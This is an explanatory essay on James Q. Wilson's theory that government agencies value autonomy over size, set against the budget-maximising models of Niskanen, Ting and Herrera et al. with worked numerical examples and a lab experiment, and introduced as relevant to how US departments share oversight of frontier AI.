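# James Q. Wilson's claim that government agencies prize autonomy over size, and what it implies for frontier AI

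## What did Wilson claim, and whom was he answering?

James Q. Wilson (1931–2012) was an American political scientist who wrote about police forces, regulators and government agencies in general. One of his best-known ideas is that the heads of agencies care more about having sole control over a set of tasks than about making their agencies grow, and that they will often pass up money or new work to keep that control. He was answering the many economists and political scientists who had supposed that agency heads want growth. The claim is decades old, but it bears on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the US departments of defense, commerce, energy and homeland security share responsibility for the risks of those models, and none of the four was created to deal with them.

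The Department of Agriculture runs food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food, but it once tried to hand the programme over to somebody else. Wilson was trying to explain behaviour like this. The policy consultant who writes online as davekasten takes the example from Wilson's 1989 book *Bureaucracy* and adds that food stamps made up two thirds of the department's budget. He gives no source for the fraction, and it may be too high for the years in question, but the programme was large on any count. Giving it up makes no sense for an agency head who wants growth above all, but it makes some sense for one who wants the department's work to fit together, because feeding poor families in cities is a different job from helping farmers and has different supporters and critics.

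A former student recalls in the Claremont Review of Books that Wilson, who taught at Harvard from 1961 to 1987, took up bureaucracy because his contract required him to teach a course in public administration. Wilson stayed with it because, as far as he could tell from his reading, nobody had yet worked out how to think about it.

### The terms

Autonomy, in Wilson's sense, is undisputed jurisdiction over a set of tasks, where jurisdiction means the range of tasks and subjects over which an agency has recognised authority. An autonomous agency has few competitors for its tasks and few constraints from political superiors on how it does them. An agency's size is its budget, its staff and the number of its responsibilities. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, gives the example of the US Reclamation Service, which a 1902 act empowered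 to develop water for irrigation but gave no say over flood control. The Service had broad political support and some freedom to act within irrigation, but no standing outside it. A small agency can therefore have more autonomy than a very large one.

An agency's core mission is the work its staff see as its reason to exist, and its critical task is what front-line staff do each day to carry out that mission. Wilson says an agency has a sense of mission when its staff widely share and approve of one understanding of its main work. He thought critical tasks were very hard to change from above. Ellison illustrates this with the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and maintains water projects. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and let citizens take part in its decisions. Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber studied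 these changes in 1979 and found that the critical task had stayed the same. The Corps delayed some new projects and modified others, but it kept developing water resources. In Ellison's reading, the Corps changed as much as it did to keep its autonomy while the politics around it shifted.

A turf contest is a dispute between agencies over who holds a jurisdiction, whether each wants it or each wants the other to take it. Ellison, drawing partly on Wilson, treats avoiding unwanted functions as a sign that an agency is guarding its autonomy, just as much as resisting encroachment by other agencies. Agencies have shared jurisdiction when two or more hold authority over the same subject. An agency's constituency consists of the outside groups and legislators who support or attack it because of what it does.

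### The view that agencies seek growth

The theorists Wilson opposed started from the self-interest of officials. Gordon Tullock published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965 and Anthony Downs published *Inside Bureaucracy* in 1967. Ellison places both in a school that explains what agencies do as a quest for more money, staff and responsibility, and less accountability. Downs held that officials pursue their collective interest by showing the public a favourable image of the agency while they seek to expand it, and that they work just as hard to avoid answering for what it does. The assumption that officials want growth is plausible, because a growing agency has more senior posts to fill, its staff have less reason to fear for their jobs, and its head has more influence in Washington. It is also convenient for social scientists, because budgets are easy to look up and a wish for control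 is much harder to measure.

William Niskanen turned the idea into an economic model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, present it this way. A legislature will pay up to B = aQ − bQ² for a quantity Q of some service. A single agency supplies it at a cost of C = cQ + dQ², and only the agency knows that cost. Its head picks the largest budget that still covers the cost. If costs are low enough, he chooses Q = a/(2b), where the budget peaks, and has money left over. If they are higher, he chooses Q = (a − c)/(b + d), where the budget just covers the cost. The best quantity for society is half of that second figure, (a − c)/(2(b + d)), because there the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. Suppose a = 10, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1. The agency receives 24 for supplying 4 units that cost 24,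 so the public gains nothing. Two units would have cost 8 and been worth 16. On this account, government grows too large because agency heads want big budgets and can get them, since only they know their agencies' costs.

Niskanen's model drew criticism well before Wilson's main books on agencies appeared. Miller and Moe find it odd that the legislature should reveal the most it would pay and then let the agency choose. Niskanen argued that the committees overseeing an agency tend to want more of its services than the whole legislature does, and can present their colleagues with a take-it-or-leave-it budget. Miller and Moe answer that studies of the appropriations committees had found them frugal. Critics more commonly objected to the motive the model gave officials. Some suggested that officials want slack, the money left after an agency has paid for the work it chooses to do, either instead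 of a large budget or as well as one. Niskanen accepted the criticism, and in 1975 he revised the model to give officials a more complicated set of values.

That revision matters for the food stamp case. Nearly all food stamp money goes to households, so the programme makes a department's budget look very large but leaves its head very little slack to spend as he likes. An official who cared only about slack might happily give the programme up. The case therefore counts against Niskanen's original theory, in which officials maximise the whole budget, but much less against his revised one.

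### The claim from 1961 to 1989

Wilson's starting point was a 1961 paper he wrote with Peter Clark. As the Claremont Review of Books describes their theory, organisations hold their members with three kinds of incentive: material ones such as pay, solidary ones such as companionship and status, and purposive ones, the satisfaction of serving a cause. The purposive incentive is the closest precursor to what Wilson later called a sense of mission. Clark and Wilson also explained relations among organisations by competition for autonomy and resources, and Wilson's later work on agencies gave priority to autonomy.

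Others had come close to Wilson's claim before him. The sociologist Philip Selznick, in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), linked an organisation's independence to its ability to form and keep a distinctive identity, which is roughly why autonomy would be worth having. Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that career officials will often accept less money if they get more control over it. In one of the cases that davekasten takes from Wilson's 1989 book, the armed services did this, accepting lower budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon. This case supports Wilson's claim better than food stamps does, because the services wanted the money for their own forces.

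Wilson put the claim most sharply in *The Investigators* (1978), a study of the FBI and the federal drug enforcement agency. On page 165, which Ellison quotes, Wilson calls the desire for autonomy "the dominant motive" and expressly ranks it above large budgets, new powers and additional employees. Ellison's quotation attributes this motive to "[bureaucracies]", but the original wording, printed in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*, is "public executives". A claim about executives concerns a few people at the top who have to defend the agency against outsiders, and it leaves open what the staff below them want. Wilson offered the claim as his own view, and it is a very broad one to base on two law enforcement agencies.

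In 1978, Wilson used "autonomy" mostly to mean freedom from people with power over the agency. In his definition, as reproduced in The New York Sun, an agency is autonomous to the degree that it can act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it. Its leaders win this freedom by gaining enough goodwill and prestige that attacking them would harm the attacker. The FBI had done this for much of its history. Wilson's most famous example is that the FBI also long stayed out of narcotics work. His definition does not mention rival agencies.

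Two years later Wilson edited *The Politics of Regulation*, in which nine authors, many of them his former students, each described a regulatory programme. John DiIulio, another student and later his co-author, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) that Wilson used the concluding chapter to attack theories that regulators are rational, self-interested budget-maximisers. DiIulio once asked him how he could reject such reasoning for officials when he had embraced it for criminals. Wilson replied that such reasoning could account for habitual lawbreaking by criminals, but not for the faithful way in which most career officials try to carry out the law. The chapter drew on a loose collection of cases, and DeLong, who reviewed the volume, found it "a bit shapeless". Nine such cases can cast doubt on a general theory of budget-seeking more easily than they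 can establish another general theory.

By 1989 Wilson's definition had changed. *Bureaucracy* describes highly autonomous agencies as having "few or no bureaucratic rivals and a minimum of political constraints" (page 182, as Ellison quotes it). Rivals now come first, which brings in the subject of turf. Wilson also considers the inside of the agency, and on page 195 he describes an autonomous agency as one with a supportive constituency and "a coherent set of tasks" on which a shared sense of mission can rest. A leader could lose autonomy in this fuller sense, without any new order from a president or a committee, by taking on a job that another agency also does or that the staff do not recognise as theirs.

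Wilson probably also retreated somewhat from the claim that autonomy is the dominant motive. DiIulio quotes a passage from the 1989 book in which officials who are free to choose respond to many incentives together, including the need to manage their workload, their colleagues' expectations and their own convictions. Wilson would be unlikely to put it that way if he still believed that one motive far outweighed the rest. An essay in the online magazine Law & Liberty similarly summarises the book as saying that officials care about budgets but don't simply maximise them. But Ellison, who worked closely with both books, cites them together as one argument and notices no retreat. Wilson could also have held both views without contradiction, because the 1989 passage describes officials in general, while the 1978 sentence was about executives.

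### A strong reading and a modest one

Wilson and Downs partly agreed. Downs's officials want to escape accountability as well as to expand, and escaping accountability is a large part of what Wilson meant by autonomy. They disagree about what an official does when growth and autonomy conflict. Ellison argues that they usually do, because an agency seldom receives new responsibilities without also receiving new legislators and interest groups to satisfy, as when the Environmental Protection Agency begins regulating something new. If Ellison is right, growth generally reduces autonomy, and an official has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Where a bigger budget brings no new overseers and no rivals, Wilson and Downs both expect the official to take the money, so such cases can't show which of them is right.

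On the strong reading of Wilson, agency heads always put autonomy ahead of size, and no budget would persuade them to accept a serious loss of control. The 1978 sentence suggests this reading, and davekasten goes at least as far when he concludes from the 1989 book that bureaucracies do not want to accumulate power at all, only to keep doing what they already do. On the modest reading, agency heads want both autonomy and size, and will often give up growth to keep control. A large enough budget increase would persuade them to give up some control, but how large depends on the agency and the task.

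The modest reading is the better one. It fits the 1989 passages, it allows for agency heads asking for more money every year, and a single director who trades independence for a bigger budget does not refute it. It also fits Wilson's doubt in the same book, which davekasten notes, that anything deserving the name of organisation theory would ever exist. But because it claims only that agencies "often" behave this way, it predicts very little until someone can say which offers an agency will refuse and why, whereas the strong reading makes a definite prediction about every offer that would cost an agency its independence.

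## Why would an agency turn down money or a new task?

Wilson's explanation starts with the people inside an agency, whose different jobs give them different things to gain or lose from a new task. He divides them into operators, who do the front-line work, managers, who coordinate the operators, and executives, who look after the agency's resources and defend it against outsiders. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, adds in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* that operators define an agency's culture by what they do and what they teach newcomers, while managers act as a buffer between the front line and the politics above. Executives decide whether to seek or fight a new task, but operators will have to perform it, so an executive who wants the task has to win over existing staff as well as satisfy new people outside the agency.

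An agency can rarely refuse a task, because Congress can assign it by law. Executives can lobby against the assignment beforehand, or ask Congress to move the task elsewhere afterwards, as the Department of Agriculture did with food stamps. They can also keep the task but give it few staff and little attention. Operators sometimes neglect a task without anyone at the top deciding that they should. In an example davekasten takes from Wilson, workplace safety inspectors wrote up clear but minor safety violations rather than health hazards, which mattered more but were harder to measure.

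### What a sense of mission does for an agency

Government executives have weak tools for motivating people. In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson lists three constraints that bind agencies much more tightly than firms. An agency cannot lawfully keep its earnings for the private benefit of its members, its administrators cannot allocate staff, money and equipment as they prefer, and it must serve goals that outsiders chose. Because staff can't share a surplus, a bigger budget doesn't make them richer, except for those who get any senior posts it creates. Administrators also can't move money around freely, so new money usually comes tied to a new task. An executive who accepts $40 million for a task that costs $40 million has no extra money for the agency's other work.

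A sense of mission partly makes up for this. Wilson treats it as an incentive in its own right (pages 157–158), because people who believe in their work put effort into it without extra pay. In davekasten's account of the book, Social Security Administration employees cheered when their hours grew to include nights and weekends, because they could then serve pensioners better. A shared mission also reduces the need for supervision. Wilson (1989) holds that each agency builds its culture on its critical tasks, and staff who share a culture tend to make the same decision in the same situation without waiting for orders.

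Ellison attributes this agreement partly to professional training. Foresters have dominated the Forest Service since it began, and he argues that people from a single profession define problems and solutions in similar ways. The Environmental Protection Agency had no such agreement. In the late 1970s, its economists and Carter administration officials tried to replace direct commands to polluters with market incentives. The agency's lawyers thought this would violate the due process protections of the Clean Air Act, its scientists objected on technical grounds, and the proposals failed. That dispute concerned a new method for the agency's existing work, so it is only indirect evidence about new tasks. But an unfamiliar task usually creates a similar problem, because it needs people with different training. They will judge success differently from the existing staff and compete with them for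 money and promotion. The existing staff may see the task as "a distraction", which is how Wilson described the Department of Agriculture's view of food stamps.

A task can be quite different from an agency's other work without doing this damage. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, notes that the Forest Service has performed a very wide range of tasks with great success. Its foresters probably regarded most of them as forestry. If so, the damage depends on whether the staff can see a new task as their own kind of work, and Congress will find that hard to judge before it assigns the task.

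### New overseers and new ways to fail

Ting lists extra costs, extra opportunities for failure and the loss of a sense of mission among Wilson's reasons why an agency might refuse a new task, though he thinks all three need more careful argument than Wilson gave them. Ellison also expects a new task to bring new overseers. A committee that takes an interest in an agency because of one task can ask about its other tasks too, so the executive may lose some control over work he already had.

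The source of the money matters for the same reason. Ellison describes how the Los Angeles Board of Water Commissioners can spend without approval from the mayor or the city council because its revenues go into a separate water fund. If the board accepted a new task paid for from the city's general fund, it would have more money, but the council would vote on part of its budget every year. A director who valued the board's independence could reasonably prefer the smaller budget.

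Executives also have to answer for failures they couldn't see coming. Kettl's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, people at the NASA contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the rocket motors fail. A NASA launch manager rejected the warning, and the agency's top executives never heard it. This happened in NASA's central line of work, where its managers had long experience. In an unfamiliar task, executives will have even less idea which warnings to take seriously and which managers to trust, and fewer friends in the field to defend them afterwards.

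### Wilson's six rules

On pages 189 to 192 of *Bureaucracy*, Wilson turns this reasoning into six rules for executives who want autonomy. Two are about claiming and defending work, and four are about avoiding it.

Executives should look for tasks that nobody else performs. They then have no rival to displace, Congress can't compare their results with another agency's, and they can define the job to suit their own staff. But some tasks are unclaimed because every executive who considered them decided they were thankless, so being unclaimed isn't enough reason to take a task.

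Agencies should also fight any organisation that tries to take over their existing tasks. Once a rival does part of the work, Congress has somewhere else to send the money, and the agency can no longer claim to be the only one that understands the subject. The US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission, which the United States shares with Mexico, fought off an attempt by the Bureau of Reclamation to take over its operations. Ellison reports that the Section argued that a 1944 water treaty gave it unique jurisdiction. Downs would have predicted the same fight, because the Section would presumably have lost staff and budget as well as control if the Bureau had succeeded.

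Wilson disagrees with the growth theorists more clearly when he advises executives to avoid tasks far from their agency's core mission. The FBI avoided narcotics work partly because its director, J. Edgar Hoover, feared it would lead to corruption and scandal.

He also advises them to be wary of joint ventures. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2014) shows why with a simple model. One agency holds a project and can keep it, hand it over or share it with a partner. If the partner is willing to work, sharing raises total output but lowers the first agency's chance of winning a prize that only one of them can have, such as favourable publicity. The paper defines a turf war as a case where the agency keeps the project although sharing would have been better for society. The most capable agencies share with any partner who will work, presumably because they expect to win the prize anyway.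 Agencies of middling ability may refuse to share when the prize is very large, and people in the paper's laboratory experiment behaved in much the same way.

In 1978, Wilson described a real case of this at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA based each regional office's funding for undercover drug purchases on its past arrests. A single heroin network could cross six regions, but each office had a reason to keep its informants to itself so it could take credit for the case. Herrera and colleagues add that the DEA then set up task forces across regions, but the offices were reluctant to lend their best agents, and it was hard to decide who deserved credit for a success. If offices of one agency behave like this under a common director, separate agencies will probably find sharing at least as hard. However, Herrera and colleagues note that competition can be fiercer within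 an organisation than between organisations.

Ellison is more optimistic about cooperation and proposes that agencies which work willingly with others are more likely to keep their autonomy. He points to the compromises that the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation negotiated over developing water in the Missouri Valley, which helped to settle each agency's jurisdiction and made it harder for anyone to create another water agency. But Wilson could accept this example, since agencies that divide jurisdiction between them each control their own part. His warning applies to ventures in which agencies do the same work together and nobody can say afterwards which of them did it.

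Executives should avoid tasks that will divide their constituencies or turn them hostile, because an agency depends on its supporters to defend its budget and its freedom of action. If a new task helps some supporters and hurts others, the ones it hurts will complain to Congress. This rule is less convincing than the others. Ellison observes that an agency with a single powerful client can lose control of its own decisions, as the Grazing Service did to ranchers. The Forest Service and the Grazing Service's successor, the Bureau of Land Management, both acquired mandates to manage land for many uses. This helped them resist their traditional clients, because environmentalists and others now had a say too. These agencies had more critics and were probably freer as a result. Whether a divided constituency reduces an agency's autonomy seems to depend on whether one group dominated the agency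 before.

Finally, executives should avoid what Wilson calls learned vulnerabilities, the kinds of failure that have already brought the agency punishment. A second scandal of the same kind does more harm than the first, because outsiders will say the agency had been warned. Executives may therefore avoid a type of work long after the people and circumstances behind the original failure have gone, so two agencies with similar skills and missions can respond quite differently to the same offer. The rule is also easy to abuse, since most old agencies have some past embarrassment that could explain a refusal after the fact.

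### When executives claim a task and when they avoid it

An executive who wants autonomy can therefore seize one task and refuse another. Herrera and colleagues read Wilson as saying that whether an agency wants new jurisdiction depends largely on the competition it faces. Wilson's rules imply that three other conditions also matter.

| Condition | Executives tend to claim the task when | Executives tend to avoid it when |
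|---|---|---|
| Fit with the core mission | existing staff regard it as their own kind of work | it needs different staff with a different idea of success |
| Exclusivity | their agency would hold it alone | other agencies would hold authority over it too |
| Strength of rivals | rivals are weak, or could use the task to move in on the agency's existing work | a stronger rival would lead the work and take the credit |
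| Unity of constituencies | their supporters all want the agency to do it | it would split their supporters or create new enemies |

If all four conditions point the same way, the prediction is easy. More often they will conflict, and Wilson's rules don't specify how much weight to give each. For example, a task may suit the staff perfectly but belong partly to a powerful rival.

Executives can also influence the conditions. Ellison writes that the Army Corps of Engineers won a water project on California's Kings River that was clearly meant to help farmers with irrigation. The Corps showed that the project would also control floods, which was work it already did. So an agency that wants a task can sometimes make it look like part of its core mission. An observer who judges the fit from what the agency says will then wrongly conclude that the agency wanted the task because it fit.

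### An invented example

The Bridge Service, an invented agency, has a budget of $200 million and employs engineers to look for cracks in road bridges. Congress offers it 20% more, or $40 million a year, to help protect bridges from sabotage. It would share this task with a police agency and an intelligence agency, which both know far more about saboteurs. The Service's part of the work would cost $38 million.

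The Service would gain a larger budget, some senior posts and $2 million of slack, which is 1% of its present budget. In return, it would have to recruit investigators and put them beside engineers who think the Service exists to find cracks. The committees that oversee the police and intelligence agencies would start calling its director to hearings. The police would probably get most of the credit for any plot the three agencies stopped, but reporters would certainly question the Bridge Service if somebody blew up a bridge. A director who cared only about size, or only about slack, would accept. The kind of director Wilson describes would probably try to avoid the task, perhaps by offering to lend the police some engineers.

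Suppose Congress instead gave the task to the Service alone, with everything else unchanged. The director would no longer have to share the credit or worry about what the other two agencies were doing. But he would still have to hire investigators, and he would now take all the blame for a failure. He would be less reluctant, but he might well still refuse, because having sole control of the task wouldn't make it suit his staff.

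If the two rivals remained but the task were instead to look for cracks in railway bridges, the engineers would be glad to do it. The director would probably accept, then spend the next few years trying to persuade Congress that one agency should inspect every bridge in the country, which would make him look just like one of Downs's empire-builders.

Even when a task is a poor fit, the strength of an agency's rivals can affect whether it accepts. In the sabotage example, if the rivals were two small offices with few staff and no allies in Congress, instead of the police and intelligence agencies, the Service could lead the work, take most of the credit and hire the investigators on its own terms. The director might then accept, particularly if he could keep the investigators in a separate unit away from the engineers.

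Suppose now that the state highway departments, which have always defended the Service's budget, fear that inspecting railway bridges will leave it less time for roads. The railway companies also object to an inspector who could close their lines. The engineers still want the work, but the director may refuse it, especially if Congress once punished the Service for closing a bridge that turned out to be safe.

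The amount of money can change the answer too. If the sabotage task cost only $15 million, the original offer would leave the Service with $25 million to spend on its engineers, assuming Congress let it. Many directors would put up with two rivals and some extra hearings for that, which is consistent with the modest reading of Wilson.

The director also has to consider what will happen if he refuses. Suppose the police agency would then get the whole task, along with the power to inspect bridges for weak points. It would be doing part of the Service's own work, and in a few years it might ask for the rest. Wilson's advice to avoid distant tasks and shared ones now conflicts with his advice to fight organisations that want your tasks. The director might well accept the task to keep the police out and then, since his engineers still don't want it, assign as few people to it as he can. For the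 public this could be worse than an open refusal, because Congress would believe the Service was protecting the bridges and would have no reason to ask anyone else.

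## Does the argument hold when it is written as a model?

A formal model of Wilson's argument must specify what an agency wants, how much a failure hurts it and what Congress can do if it refuses a task. Ting built such a model partly because he found Wilson's explanation of such refusals too loose, and he sets out three objections to it in a footnote.

He thinks an agency's sense of mission is as poor a guide in advance as technical similarity, the common-sense standard of giving a new task to the agency with the most closely related skills. In the 1930s, it was not obvious to policymakers whether the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission should regulate food and drug advertising. When the Social Security Administration later took on disability insurance, people could see only afterwards how badly it coped. If observers judge whether a task fitted an agency's mission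 only after seeing how it turned out, they can explain any result, so the idea of mission doesn't help them predict one.

Ting's objection about cost is simpler. If a new task is expensive, the legislature can pay for it. He accepts that legislators may underestimate what an agency with several tasks needs, or may pay late. But he suspects that if they know the costs, an agency that complains about them is really worried about losing slack. Failure is certainly bad for an agency, but how bad depends on the punishment that follows, which Wilson doesn't specify.

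These objections are fair, but they don't address Wilson's central point, that a new task can bring rivals and overseers. Ting mentions these in another footnote and mostly leaves them to other kinds of model. So he has criticised three supporting reasons for refusing a task, but not the claim that executives value autonomy.

### What the agency gains and loses

In Ting's model, a legislature gives an agency a budget B and a task that either succeeds or fails. The agency chooses the probability of success, φ, at a cost of mφ², so each improvement costs more than the one before. It keeps any unspent budget as slack. The agency values a success at w and a failure at z, and these values can reflect pressure from outsiders such as the president.

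In Ting's model, the legislature sees whether the task succeeded but not how hard the agency tried. It can promise a bonus for success. Ting interprets this bonus broadly, as lighter oversight, friendly appointees, a better budget next year or more autonomy for the programme. Autonomy therefore enters the model only as one way to reward an agency.

Without a bonus, the agency's payoff is

wφ + z(1 − φ) − mφ² + B.

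Raising φ slightly turns some failures into successes. For each unit of φ, this is worth w − z to the agency and adds 2mφ to the cost, so the agency stops where the two are equal, at φ* = (w − z)/2m. If the budget is too small to pay for φ*, the agency spends all of it on the task. Any money beyond the cost of φ* becomes slack and has no effect on the work.

In Ting's model, an agency's effort depends only on the gap between its payoff from success and its payoff from failure. An agency that gains 0.5 from a success and nothing from a failure will work as hard as one that gains nothing from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure. The first agency has more reason to want the task, but this doesn't matter in the model because the law assigns every task and no agency can refuse one.

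### An example of refusal

The following example, which is not Ting's, takes his payoff function and adds the option of refusing. An agency that refuses gets a payoff of zero, meaning it receives no money and no blame for what happens next.

Let m = 1, w = 0 and z = −0.5, so the agency gets no credit for a success but suffers for a failure. It chooses φ* = 0.25, and the work costs 0.25², or 0.0625. Because it fails three times in four, it expects to lose 0.375 from failures. Its expected payoff is B − 0.375 − 0.0625, or B − 0.4375. It therefore refuses any budget below 0.4375, which is seven times what the work costs.

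If z is 0 instead, the agency accepts any budget. It also does no work, because it gains nothing from a success and loses nothing from a failure.

| What the agency expects | w | z | Effort φ* | Cost of the work | Lowest budget it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for failure | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| No consequences either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| Reward for success | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | any |
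| A loss from holding the task, whatever the result | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The bottom row comes closest to a loss of autonomy in Wilson's sense, because the task brings new overseers and rivals who stay whether it goes well or badly. This agency is nearly as reluctant to take the task as the one that fears punishment. But if Congress forces the task on both, the agency that fears punishment will make some effort, while the one that has only lost autonomy will take the money and do nothing. So we can't tell from an agency's refusal which worry it has, but we might be able to tell from its behaviour after Congress overrules it.

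The legislature may be unable to gain by paying the agency to accept the task. In Ting's model, the legislature values a success at 1, so the frightened agency's effort is worth 0.25 to it. That is four times what the work costs, but less than the 0.4375 the agency demands. If the legislature offered a budget of 0.25 plus a bonus of 0.5 for success, the agency would succeed half the time and would be just willing to accept. But the legislature would pay 0.5 on average for work worth 0.5, and no other mix of budget and bonus would leave it better off. A legislature that can impose the task, as in Ting's own version, would provide only 0.0625 and leave the agency worse off.

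This preserves an important part of Wilson's argument. Ting is right that the legislature could cover the cost of a task, but an agency can still sensibly refuse one that Congress has funded in full, or even several times over, because the money it wants is compensation for something else.

The example also supports Ting in several ways. The frightened agency refuses only because of the value of z, and it would accept if Congress stopped punishing failure. An agency that cared only about slack and blame, and not about autonomy, would behave the same way. A large enough budget also overcomes the refusal, since every agency in the table accepts 0.5. That fits the modest reading of Wilson but not the strong one. The outcome also depends on what happens to an agency that refuses. If criticism for refusing lowered the frightened agency's payoff by 0.2, it would accept any budget above 0.2375.

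### One agency or two?

Ting uses his model for a different purpose, to work out when a legislature should give two tasks to one agency and when it should split them between two. He finds that it should separate the tasks if the agency is at least as keen as the legislature on at least one of them, and combine them if the agency is less keen on both. The legislature values a success at 1 and would choose φ = 1/2m if it did the work itself, so an agency is keener than the legislature on a task if w − z is greater than 1.

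A keen agency with only one task is easy to control, because the legislature can give it the exact cost of the effort the legislature wants and the agency will spend all of it on the work. Control is harder when the agency also has a task it cares about less, because it can move money between the two. Suppose m = 1 for both tasks and the agency's w − z is 1.5 for one and 0.5 for the other. With a separate agency for each task, the legislature spends 0.3125 in total and gets success rates of 50% and 25%. If it gives the same total to a single agency, the success rate rises to 53% on the favoured task and falls to 18% on the other.

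Ting's real-world example is close air support, which means attacks by aircraft on enemy forces very near friendly troops. The Army and the Marine Corps want it badly because they have troops on the ground. The Air Force has traditionally preferred to hit targets farther from the front, which needs less coordination with the other services and carries less risk of killing friendly troops. If the Air Force held all military aircraft, it would probably divert money from close air support. Ting therefore thinks it makes sense for the Army and Marines to keep their own aircraft, even though this looks wasteful.

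Giving reluctant agencies more money produces only slack, so the legislature needs bonuses, and it can design better ones for an agency with two tasks. Suppose m = 1 and nobody in the agencies cares whether either task succeeds. With two agencies, the legislature's best offer is a bonus of 1/3 for each success. Each agency then succeeds 17% of the time, and the legislature gains 0.17. With one agency handling both tasks, the legislature could pay 0.2 for a single success but 1.4 for two. Each success then makes the other more valuable to the agency, so it tries harder at both and succeeds at each 20% of the time. The legislature's gain rises to 0.20.

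This advantage exists only if the legislature can link the bonuses and an agency believes that the legislature will pay them. Ting points out that no court will enforce such a political promise, though he argues that repeated dealings over annual budgets can make up for this. If the legislature can't offer bonuses at all, separating the tasks is always at least as good as combining them.

Ting gives the formation of NASA from several existing organisations between 1958 and 1960 as an example of a merger of reluctant agencies, and the separation of the Air Force from the Army in 1947 as an example of a split. He doesn't measure how keen any of these organisations were. He suggests ways to test his predictions against records of reorganisations and votes in Congress but leaves the tests to others, so his results show what follows from his assumptions and not yet how Congress behaves.

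In a later model, *Policymaking with Multiple Agencies*, Bils (2020) derives a different rule, based on how much two agencies disagree with each other. He finds that Congress gets better policy from two agencies when they disagree strongly, because they may gather more information, although they share it less honestly. When they want similar things, Congress may prefer one agency, so that neither can leave the work to the other. This rule could easily conflict with Ting's, for instance where two agencies both care less than Congress does but want quite different policies.

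Ting also suggests that even agencies that want only money might resist new tasks, because the legislature combines tasks to get better value, and its gain comes out of the agency's bonuses. This would weaken Wilson's case, since resistance to a new task would then be no evidence against the growth theorists. But Ting raises this only as a suggestion for future work, and it doesn't hold in the bonus example above, where the single agency collects 0.12 in expected bonuses, slightly more than the combined 0.11 that two separate agencies would collect.

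### Competing for credit

Ting's agencies never face rivals, which are the main subject of the turf war model by Herrera and colleagues. In that model, the agency that holds a project risks losing a prize if it shares the work. Each agency has a productivity θ between 0 and 1, which is the output it adds to the project if it works, and working costs k. Both agencies receive a benefit g per unit of output, whoever produces it, and the prize is worth β per unit of output. If they share the project, an agency's chance of winning the prize is (1 + its own output − its partner's output)/2, so two equally productive agencies have even chances.

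Having sole control makes an agency more willing to work. An agency that holds a project alone will work if its productivity, θ, is above k/(g + β). It needs to be more productive than that to work on a shared project, because it might put in the effort and still lose the prize. With g = 0.1, β = 0.8 and k = 0.58, the thresholds are about 0.64 for a project it holds alone and 0.73 for one it shares. An agency with θ = 0.7 would therefore work on its own project but not on a shared one. This is a good reason to follow Wilson's advice to look for tasks that nobody else performs, even for an agency that doesn't value independence for its own sake.

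It also gives the holder a reason to hand a project over. If the only available partner would put no effort into a shared project, and the holder is no better at the work than the partner, the holder does best by giving the partner sole control and benefiting from what it produces. The holder wants the work done, though an outsider might think it was avoiding an unwanted task.

Herrera and colleagues first wrote the model with a fixed prize, such as a promotion to a particular post, and agencies that know only their own productivity. An agency offered a share of a project has to guess how productive the holder is. The most productive holders are the most willing to share, so the agency should expect a productive competitor and will work only if it is fairly productive itself. Unproductive holders may keep the project, because a sole holder collects the whole prize however little it produces.

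The later paper includes a formula for this version, which assumes that the holder always works and that every productivity from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to each agency and the partner loses 0.5 by working. With a prize of 0.6, every holder shares. With a prize of 0.7, holders with a productivity below 0.3 keep the project to themselves, and a prize of 1.5 raises that threshold to 0.75. A small prize isn't ideal either, because it gives partners less reason to work.

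Herrera and colleagues had changed the main model by the time the paper appeared in the Journal of Public Economics in 2017. Each agency now knows the other's productivity, and the prize grows with the project's output. The least productive holders now share the project with a highly productive partner, because the prize is worth little if they work alone. Only holders of middling productivity may still refuse to share.

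### The laboratory experiment

Herrera and colleagues tested this version in 2013 on 192 people at Columbia University, divided into 24 groups of eight. In each of 60 rounds, a computer paired people at random within their group and assigned one member of each pair to hold the project. The instructions described investments by "Player A" and "Player B", with no mention of agencies. The partner's productivity was always 0.95, and the holder's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The total reward for a given amount of output stayed the same, but the prize made up 15%, 50%, 80% or 95% of it, which gave twelve combinations. The players divided the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, so luck did not affect a round's result. The experimenters paid everyone for one round chosen at random.

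When the prize was 95% of the reward, the paper's payoff formula gives the middling holder 58 points for keeping the project and 42 for sharing it with a partner who works. The pair together would get 65 points if the holder kept it and 206 if they shared it. When the prize was 80% of the reward, the holder would get 37 points for keeping the project and 51 for sharing it, so the holder's interest no longer conflicted with the pair's.

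Participants followed these incentives closely. Holders of middling productivity kept the project at most 8% of the time when the prize was 80% of the reward or less, but 84% of the time when it was 95%. Holders of low or high productivity kept it at most 9% of the time, whatever the size of the prize. Pairs earned 31% of the highest possible total where the model predicted a turf war, and 89% where it predicted that both would work together.

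The one clear departure from the theory was that many weak holders gave up the project altogether when their best choice was to share and let the partner do the work. This happened mostly where the two choices paid nearly the same, so it doesn't count much against the model.

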